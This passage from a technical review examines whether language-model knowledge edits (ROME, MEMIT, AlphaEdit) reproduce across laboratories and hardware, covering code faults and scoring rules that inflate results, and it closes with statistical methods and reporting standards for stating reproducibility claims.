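The unedited model's forced-choice scores are almost identical in the two studies. Efficacy differs by one item in 2,000, and specificity, measured on 20,000 prompts, matches to two decimal places. If 1% of those prompts had flipped at random, the two totals would typically differ by about 14 prompts, or 0.07 percentage points, so probably far fewer flipped. This is weak evidence about hardware because the two machines may have been alike. Fang and colleagues used a single NVIDIA A40, but Suresh and Hariharan don't report their GPU or library versions.

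After editing, the same forced-choice scores differ by 0.35 to 1.08 points. Recomputing the edit therefore seems to add more variation than testing the same weights twice. The cause could be the random texts used in the search for target values, the libraries or the chip, but the published details are not enough to tell which.

Suresh and Hariharan's ZsRE results for GPT2-XL differ from the original's more than their claim of a close match suggests. Efficacy was 93.05 ± 0.44 in the rerun and 94.81 ± 0.30 in the original. If the stated errors are taken at face value, this gap of 1.76 points is more than three times the combined error of 0.53 points. Generalization was 2.12 points lower in the rerun, about three times its combined error.

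Suresh and Hariharan's errors don't include variation between runs. If runs varied by a point, as they do with some editors, a gap of 1.76 points would be unremarkable. In the original paper, Fang and colleagues report an efficacy of 98.90% with an error of 0.10 points. The standard error for that score on 2,000 pass-or-fail items is 0.23 points, so their errors must measure something else.

The two teams may have tested GPT2-XL on different facts. Before editing, it scored 22.19% on ZsRE efficacy in the original study and 23.70% in the rerun. Generalization, which is measured on rephrased questions, differed far more, at 31.30% and 22.82%. The 31.30% may be a misprint, because it is nine points above the efficacy score, while the other two unedited models scored slightly lower on rephrased questions than on the original wording.

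### Generated text and a suspected caching fault

The original and rerun results differ most in consistency, the similarity between generated text and reference articles. The edited Llama3-8B scored 32.40 in the original and 3.44 in the rerun. The original score was 2.7 times the rerun's on GPT-J and 15 times on GPT2-XL.

Rounding is very unlikely to explain the gap, because it should hardly change an average over 2,000 cases. The edit can't fully explain it either, because the unedited Llama3-8B showed a similar gap. In the rerun, the unedited model scored 3.55, about the same as a model that ROME had badly damaged in the original experiments (3.31).

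Suresh and Hariharan suspect a fault in the function that generates the text. It processes several prompts together and sets up its stored attention data according to the shortest one, which may misalign the data for longer prompts. When they replaced it with a standard function and ran prompts one at a time, the unedited model's consistency moved closer to the published value. The edited model's consistency stayed low, and its text was still incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the code or the edit caused these problems.

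If Fang and colleagues used the same function, a fault in the official code also doesn't explain why the original scores were high. Suresh and Hariharan had to change the dependencies, so a newer library may handle the stored data differently. Alternatively, the published scores may have come from another version of the code.

They found a clearer testing fault when they applied AlphaEdit to Gemma2-2B. The model's tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker to every string, including the answer "Paris", so the scoring code looked up the probability of the marker instead of the word, and the model scored close to zero. After they corrected the fault, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 as the capital of France and "Berlin" 0.0001. AlphaEdit still failed on this model, but the first scores would have made even a working, unedited model look broken.

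### ROME's code and ROME's equation

Running a method's original code may not test the method as published. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that ROME's code computed a different update from the one in the ROME paper.

The difference lies in the key. To help an edit work in different contexts, ROME places short random texts before the prompt and averages the resulting keys. Call that average $\bar k$, and call the key from the bare prompt $k_o$. The published rule uses the average throughout:

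$$\Delta = (v_* - W\bar k)\,\frac{\bar k^{T}C^{-1}}{\bar k^{T}C^{-1}\bar k}$$

The code used the bare prompt's key in two places:

$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{\bar k^{T}C^{-1}}{\bar k^{T}C^{-1}k_o}$$

Under the second rule, multiplying the edited matrix by $k_o$ still gives exactly $v_*$, so the model answers the edit's own prompt as intended. But the denominator in the code measures how well two vectors line up and can be close to zero, whereas the denominator in the published rule measures the size of one vector and is always positive.

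In a simplified case where $C$ is the identity, $\bar k = (1, 0)$ and $k_o = (0.1, 1)$, the published denominator is 1 and the code's is 0.1, so the code's update is about ten times larger for the same residual. The bare prompt still gets the right value, because its key's component along $\bar k$ is only 0.1. A prompt whose key is close to $\bar k$ gets ten times the intended change. A small denominator also magnifies rounding differences. If two machines compute denominators that differ by 0.0001, the update changes by 0.01% when the denominator is 1 and by about 10% when it is 0.001.

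Gupta and colleagues compared the original ROME code with a corrected version, r-ROME, on GPT-J, using 5,000 facts from CounterFact. They first made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, then made all 5,000 on the same copy, one after another.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies, original code | 99.92% | 96.29% | 75.80% |
| Fresh copies, r-ROME | 99.74% | 99.09% | 80.62% |
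| One copy, original code | 62.43% | 59.12% | 52.05% |
| One copy, r-ROME | 97.92% | 96.23% | 59.52% |

When each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, the faulty code had slightly higher efficacy and, on GPT2-XL, a slightly higher overall score (89.35 against 89.18), so single-edit tests on that model would not have revealed the fault. In a long series of edits, one bad edit was enough to make the model collapse. Using the bare prompt's key throughout also prevented most of the damage to efficacy, which suggests that mixing the two keys caused the problem.

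In later papers, "ROME" doesn't always refer to the same algorithm. When a team compares its ROME scores with published ones, its scores may come from the corrected code and the published ones from the original.

### Changing the rules of the test

The scoring rules can affect the reported success rate as much as the editing method does. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested single edits on questions that the unedited models had answered incorrectly. On Llama-2-7B, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% when a judge marked the model's freely generated answers, while editing papers typically report about 96%.

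Part of the gap comes from teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct tokens during the test. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", each word is one token, and the edited model begins with "Albert". An ordinary user would see a wrong answer. Under teacher forcing, "Albert" counts as one error and is replaced with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word. If the model then produces "Conrad" and "Röntgen", it scores two out of three.

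The ZsRE scores in the AlphaEdit rerun appear to give this kind of partial credit. Before editing, Llama3-8B's efficacy was 37.02% with a standard error of 0.68. Marking each of the 2,000 cases as either right or wrong would give a standard error of 1.08.

Yang and colleagues changed the test of Llama-3-8B one step at a time, using 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. "Fine-tuning" here means a restricted form that updates only a few weights, and the ROME column uses r-ROME.

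| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stop feeding in the correct tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Use a language model as judge, with no partial credit | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Removing the correct tokens lowered scores by 8 to 14 points, and the last change lowered them by 17 to 23. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model would have written next. Without the cutoff, some models repeated the answer over and over. Others added something false, such as one that correctly gave "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

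How much each test rule matters depends on the others. Without task instructions, feeding in the correct tokens did not change fine-tuning's score and changed ROME's by less than two points, but letting the model decide where to stop lowered fine-tuning's score from 100% to 20.2%.

These rules also determine how much the machine can affect the results. The usual test stops after a few tokens and corrects any early mistake before continuing, so a flipped token has little chance to change later ones. Two machines could therefore produce nearly the same results on this test but different complete answers in many cases. Yang and colleagues did not compare machines, so their experiments don't measure this effect.

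### Failures that the usual scores miss

On a forced-choice test, a model that has lost all its knowledge still picks the right one of two answers about half the time, so even a score of 60% can come from a badly damaged model. In Fang and colleagues' results for ROME on Llama3-8B, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 64.40% on CounterFact's forced-choice test and 2.01% on ZsRE's stricter top-prediction test. For PRUNE on GPT-J, the scores were 86.15% and 0.15%. These gaps are not purely an effect of scoring, because each pair of scores comes from two different sets of edits and Fang and colleagues had to write their own version of PRUNE. They still show that a respectable CounterFact score can be weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

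High editing scores can also hide damage, as they did in Anand's experiments. After Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama3.2-3B, efficacy was 97.45% and generalization 90.92%. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.09 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 0.58 to 0.07 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. ZsRE specificity rose slightly, from 28.19% to 29.62%.

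Sometimes the standard scores themselves are suspect. Suresh and Hariharan continued up to 10,000 edits and reported these results:

| Edits | Llama3-8B: efficacy | Llama3-8B: MMLU | GPT-J: efficacy | GPT-J: sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.25% | 0.62 | 99.80% | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 49.02% | 0.52 | 48.28% | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 69.35% | 0.11 | 97.83% | 0.55 |

At 5,000 edits, efficacy was at chance in all four models tested, but Llama3-8B and GPT-J still had most of their general abilities. Suresh and Hariharan suggest AlphaEdit may have run out of unused directions for new facts, but they leave open whether GPT-J's later recovery is real.

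The recovery from 48% to 97.83% is hard to believe if the scores come from one continuous series of edits. The final test covers all 10,000 facts, so even if the newest 5,000 all passed, about 96% of the first 5,000 must also have passed. Those facts had scored 48% at the halfway point, and inserting other facts should not restore them. A failed run or a testing fault at 5,000 edits is more likely. A second laboratory would report that AlphaEdit fails on GPT-J if it stopped at 5,000 edits and that it works if it stopped at 10,000.

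### How far the causes can be ranked

Changes to the scoring rules and to the code have shifted edited models' results by tens of points. ROME's mixed keys lowered efficacy by 35 points over 5,000 edits, and the least accurate of Liu and colleagues' three programs lowered it by ten points over 10,000. Changing the seed usually shifts an editing score by two points or less. The effect of edit order ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

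The available measurements don't show whether the seed or the machine affects model edits more. In AlphaFold 3, the seed mattered more. For language models, Yuan and colleagues found a standard deviation of about one point on MATH500, which is within the range found across seeds in editing experiments, but they used unedited models and a different test.

The ranking also changes when two laboratories cooperate. They can easily remove the largest causes of variation by using the same code, seeds, edit order and scoring rules. If they also share the edited weights, most of the remaining variation comes from the environment. This variation is probably small for a forced-choice test, but it could still determine whether a safety edit passes when it has to succeed on every critical prompt.

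Library versions are hard to place in this ranking because they are part of the environment, but a new version can change what a program does as well as how it rounds. If a library change caused the drop in AlphaEdit's consistency from 32.40 to 3.44, the environment caused the biggest gap between the two laboratories, and more precise arithmetic would not have closed it.

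## What evidence a reproducibility claim needs

The gap between AlphaEdit's two consistency scores, 32.40 and 3.44, remains unexplained because the two laboratories may have differed in several ways. A planned comparison avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. The team running it also has to decide in advance which of the three levels of reproducibility it wants to claim, because each needs different evidence.

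### Matching the evidence to the claim

A claim that results are bit-identical needs hashes of the edited weights and of the logits for every test prompt. Hashing only the generated text isn't enough, because two machines can generate the same text from slightly different logits.

The team should hash the numbers rather than whole files. In the AlphaFold 3 experiments, each structure file contained a timestamp, so the file hashes would have differed even when the structures matched. The files also stored coordinates to only three decimals. Pazienza called two structures bit-identical if those printed coordinates agreed, so a difference in the fourth decimal could have gone unnoticed.

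Matching hashes are evidence only for the prompts and batch sizes the team ran. Because prompt length and batch size can change which kernel runs, the test set should include short and long prompts, run one at a time and in batches.

A numerical claim needs a tolerance that the team set before running the second machine. The team also needs to report the largest logit difference it then measured and the number of items with margins of at most twice the tolerance, which are too close to call.

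For a statistical claim, the team needs matched results for each item, repeated runs, and an equivalence bound, which is the largest difference in success rates it would treat as unimportant. If the model samples its answers, Yuan and colleagues advise averaging several runs, with more runs for 16-bit arithmetic and small datasets. For a single run with greedy decoding, they recommend FP32.

### A test plan

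With two environments, A and B, the plan has four parts:

1. Test the unedited model in both environments, as a control.
2. Compute the edit in A and test the finished weights in both environments. This is the shipped edit.
3. Compute the edit again in B, with the same facts, seeds and edit order, and test those weights in both environments.
4. Within each environment, repeat a test with nothing changed, and repeat it again after recompiling the software. Do the same for the editing procedure.

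| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Same weights tested twice in A | Variation between runs, for instance from unordered addition or server batching |
| Same weights tested in A before and after recompilation | A change of kernel |
| Unedited model tested in A and B | The environment's effect on testing, without an edit |
| Shipped edit tested in A and B | The environment's effect on testing the edited model |
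| Edits computed in A and B, both tested in A | The environment's effect on computing the edit |
| Edits computed twice in A with the same seed and order | Variation in the editing procedure on one machine |
| Edits computed in A with different seeds or orders | The effect of the seed or order |

Copying B's weights back to A requires one more test run, but it separates the effect of computing the edit in B from the effect of testing it in B.

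Running the unedited model on both machines as a control shows whether editing has made the model more sensitive to its environment. If 1% of specificity items flip between the machines before the edit and 3% flip afterwards, the edit has probably moved more items close to a tie. Flips are a poor control on the edit's own prompts because the unedited model nearly always prefers the old answer, often by a wide margin. Comparing how far the logits move works better on those prompts.

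In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) carried out the part of such a plan that tests the unedited model. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16 on 25,282 items, first on eight H100s and then with one change at a time.

| Change from the first run | Items that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
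| A different inference engine | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| A100s instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 |

In the repeat run, where nothing was changed, about half as many flips occurred as in the last row (2.73%). Without that run, a reader might attribute all the flips in the last row to the new chips.

The amount of variation within a machine can differ between machines, which makes it harder to choose a baseline. In the AlphaFold 3 experiments, recompilation changed correctness on the GPU but not on the TPU, so the effect of moving between them was clear against the TPU's baseline but not against the GPU's. Pazienza reports both comparisons. For a short report, subtracting the larger within-machine rate is more cautious.

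Zhu and colleagues distinguish between agreement across machines, agreement with an FP32 reference, and correctness against an answer key. The plan would also benefit from a high-precision run that computes the edit once in FP64, where the software allows it. This would expose an inaccurate program that damages the edit equally on both machines, as the recursive inverse might.

### Comparing matched items

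Suppose a team tests a shipped edit on 2,000 prompts about separate facts and gets these results.

| | Pass on B | Fail on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass on A** | 1,682 | 18 |
| **Fail on A** | 12 | 288 |

Let $b = 18$ be the number of items that pass only on A, $c = 12$ the number that pass only on B, and $n = 2{,}000$ the total. The flip rate is

$$\frac{b+c}{n} = 1.5\%$$

and the difference in success rates is

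$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.3 \text{ points}$$

Only the flips contribute to the standard error of the difference:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)} \approx 0.27 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is $0.3 \pm 1.96 \times 0.27$, or about −0.2 to 0.8 points.

The interval is this narrow because the team matched the results item by item. If it had recorded only the two totals, 1,700 and 1,694 passes, it would have had to treat them as separate samples, giving a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of −1.9 to 2.5. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the outcome of every test instance but did not link outcomes for the same instance across conditions, so its main comparison relied on the averages of three runs.

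### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

McNemar's test, which compares the 18 flips in one direction with the 12 in the other, gives a p-value of 0.36. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur 36% of the time. The result is therefore no clear evidence of a difference between the machines, but it doesn't show that they agree.

The fewer items a team tests, the easier it is to find no significant difference. If the team had run only 200 items and found three that passed only on A and one that passed only on B, the p-value would be 0.63. That looks like better agreement, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 3 points, so machine B could be three points worse.

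To show agreement, the team must rule out differences large enough to matter. If it decided before the test that differences of up to one point in either direction were unimportant, the interval of −0.2 to 0.8 supports its claim, because every value in the interval falls within that bound. The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, requires only the 90% interval to fall within the bound, so using the 95% interval is slightly stricter.

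If the bound were 0.5 points, the same data would be inconclusive. The interval includes both zero and values above 0.5, so the team could claim neither a difference nor agreement.

A difference can also be statistically significant but within the bound. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares language models on English and Korean puzzles, set a bound of ten points. McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

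### Choosing the bound and the number of items

The bound should depend on what the claim is for. In one comparison, FisherEdit led AlphaEdit by 0.77 points on rephrased prompts. A bound of one point would be too loose to test whether that lead holds on other hardware, because a change within the bound could reverse it.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also recommends setting margins in advance, with a separate one for disagreement on individual items. One margin it suggests is two standard deviations of the original result. For edits, this would make an unstable method easier to reproduce than a stable one, because a method whose scores have a standard deviation of five points between runs would get a margin of ten points. Setting the margin at a fixed number of points avoids this.

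If the true difference is zero, a test has an 80% chance of confirming agreement within a bound $m$ when the number of items is about

$$n = \frac{(1.64 + 1.28)^2 f}{m^2}$$

where $f$ is the expected flip rate and both $f$ and $m$ are fractions, so one point is 0.01. At a flip rate of 1.5%, a bound of one point requires about 1,300 items and a bound of half a point about 5,100. If the true difference is 0.3 points, the one-point bound requires about 1,900.

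*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives sample sizes based on a similar formula that uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. Those sizes are too small for the stated 80% chance. When the true difference is zero, the result has to stay within the bound on both sides, and with the smaller sample that would happen only about 60% of the time.

The team should set the number of items and runs before it starts, because a team that keeps adding runs until the interval fits will sometimes succeed by luck. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, requires studies to report the number of runs, the sampling procedure and the stopping rule.

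Each editing score also needs its own comparison. In the A100 test by Kübler and colleagues, the 95% interval for the change in overall accuracy was about −0.06 to 0.34 points, which would have met a half-point bound if they had set one, but accuracy on one of the six benchmarks changed by 0.53 points. A pooled editing score could similarly hide a loss of specificity.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran a large multiple-subject test ten times with random sampling and dropped the items whose results never changed. This almost halved the test, and the remaining items included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit quantization caused. The shorter test is useful for finding software faults, but a reproducibility claim should be based on the full set because the shorter one missed 14% of the flips.

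### Why the flip count belongs in the report

Models with equal success rates often give different answers, as in the phone number example. Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. In 145 of them, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but some items had flipped in 128 of those. Across all the comparisons, the median flip rate was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

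Flips alone don't show that a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of the same Llama model. In one, 8.7% of items flipped and accuracy barely changed, while in the other, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.79 points because more items changed from pass to fail than from fail to pass. Publishing the number of flips in each direction, 18 and 12 in the worked example, lets readers calculate both the flip rate and the change in accuracy.

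### What zero flips prove

If no item flips, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose each item flips independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no flips among $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Items with no flips | Highest plausible flip rate |
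|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, can't replace this formula. If the data contain no flips, no resample will contain any either, so the interval will run from zero to zero. Pazienza therefore also gives the exact bound.

The same limit applies when a team checks a tolerance on only some of its prompts. If none of 300 randomly chosen calibration prompts exceeds the tolerance, up to 1% of the other prompts still might, which is about 20 of 1,960 prompts that nobody reran.

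### Items that are not independent

Test items for edits often come in related groups. A CounterFact record, for example, includes two rephrasings of the same prompt. If rounding changes the edited model's answer about Gazi University from Glasgow back to Ankara on one rephrasing, its answer on the other is more likely to change too. The record's ten prompts about other organisations are also scored by comparing the same two cities, so a slight rise in the logit for Glasgow could affect all ten.

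Treating such items as independent makes the interval too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which first adds up the results within each group:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if item $i$ passes only on A, −1 if it passes only on B, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is $\bar d$, and $g$ indexes the groups.

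For example, the 2,000 items might be four prompts on each of 500 facts, with the counts still 18 and 12. If three prompts pass only on A for each of six facts, and three pass only on B for each of four others, the standard error rises from 0.27 to 0.47 points. The 95% interval widens to about −0.6 to 1.2, so the same counts no longer support a claim of agreement within one point.

The correction can be even larger when the model answers the same item many times. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating these intervals from a table of item results, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones.

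Another option is a statistical model that gives the items in each group a shared random component. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual version assumes the same amount of variation between groups throughout, which is inaccurate if some groups contain nearly identical questions and others don't. The clustered formula doesn't require this assumption. A third option is to bootstrap whole groups. Pazienza resampled proteins rather than individual predictions, so all five seeds for a protein stayed together.

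Finding no flips is also weaker evidence when the items are related. If none of 300 prompts flips but they cover only 100 facts, one can safely conclude only that flips affect at most about 3% of facts.

When MEMIT inserts 2,000 facts together, they all depend on the same key statistics and the same matrix solve, so a rounding difference in that solve could weaken hundreds of them at once. Grouping by fact doesn't account for this shared dependence. For a claim about recomputing the edit, the 2,000 facts therefore count as one trial, however many prompts the team tests, and the team has to repeat the whole editing procedure in each environment. For a claim about one shipped edit, grouping by fact is normally enough.

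### Prompts that must pass everywhere

A safety patch has to pass every critical prompt wherever the model runs, so the team should list those prompts by name before testing. A single failure on that list means the patch has failed, even though one failure in 2,000 lowers the success rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

The test must use the number format the model will run in and the exact text it will receive, including any template. The team should also publish the smallest margin in each environment, because a prompt that passes by a thousandth of a nat on two GPUs could easily fail on a third.

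A driver or library update creates a new environment, so the team should rerun the list after each one. This takes little compute if the list contains a few hundred short prompts.

To set an upper limit on the failure rate beyond the named prompts, the team needs a separate random sample of the kind of prompts it is worried about. Passing every named prompt doesn't set that limit, because the team chose those prompts instead of drawing them at random. To show that the failure rate is plausibly no higher than about 0.5%, the team would need 600 independent prompts to all pass in each environment.

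### What to record

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Device | GPU model and number, and how the model is split among them |
| Driver and libraries | Versions of the driver, CUDA, PyTorch and inference engine; compiler and determinism settings |
| Number formats | Formats of the weights, stored attention data, key statistics and matrix solve; whether TF32 is on |
| Batches | Batch size and prompt order; on a server, a log of the batches it actually ran |
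| Seeds and edit order | A seed for each random step, and the full list of facts in order |
| Cached statistics | Hashes of the key statistics, projection matrix and target vectors, and where each came from |
| Code | Exact versions of the editing, generation and scoring code, the tokenizer and the prompt template |
| Results | An identifier, outcome and margin for every item in every environment |

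*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends recording the engine's exact code version and a container digest, a hash that identifies the whole software image. It also warns that recording a setting such as "continuous batching" doesn't show which prompts the server processed together. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to report every configuration value, including defaults, because defaults can change between versions.

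A reproducibility claim needs a specific description of the hardware and software used. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which assesses how well papers document their methods, does not accept "on a GPU" as a description of hardware and requires version numbers for software. Pazienza's recommended description of an AlphaFold 3 run is one sentence long but includes the program version, GPU, cloud machine type, library versions, attention software, determinism setting and seeds.

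The device name should come from the run itself, not from the script that requested the device. Pazienza read 28 guides from computing centres on running AlphaFold 3, and seven of them either let the same script run on any of several GPU types or suggested using CPUs when the GPUs were busy.

These guidelines cover model evaluation and AI research in general, so a team that edits models has to add the edit order and cached statistics itself.

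### Wording the claim

The claim "The edit reproduces on other hardware" is vague. The three example wordings below describe the same edit, each suited to a different amount of evidence.

A strong claim promises identical bits:

> The appendix gives the SHA-256 hash of the edited weights. On an A100 and an H100 running the published container, these weights produce bit-identical logits for all 2,000 test prompts at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32.

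A moderate claim gives the flips, the difference and the bound:

> We tested the same edited weights on an A100 and an H100, using 2,000 prompts, each about a different fact. Thirty outcomes (1.5%) differed between the GPUs, with 18 prompts passing only on the A100 and 12 only on the H100. The success rate was 0.3 percentage points higher on the A100 (95% interval −0.2 to 0.8), within the one-point bound we set before testing. We did not recompute the edit on the H100.

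A weak claim makes clear what the comparison can't establish:

> We reran the published code on an H100 and obtained a success rate of 84.7%, compared with the published 85.0%. The original report does not include per-item results or library versions, so we cannot tell how many outcomes changed or what caused the difference.

The last sentence of the moderate claim guards against the common mistake of treating evidence about copied weights as evidence about the editing method. Some reports fall between the moderate and weak versions. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports small numerical drift between GPU types and library versions that does not affect its conclusions, and cites as support a baseline result that was the same in all four subject areas. That is reasonable evidence about rates, but a claim about individual answers would also need a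 count of flips.

A team with only one machine can't make any of these claims, but it can publish the material that another laboratory would need. Few teams currently do. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original and found that none had a numerical bound set in advance and none came with published results for individual items on the tasks in question. A file of these results for a few thousand items takes up only a few megabytes.
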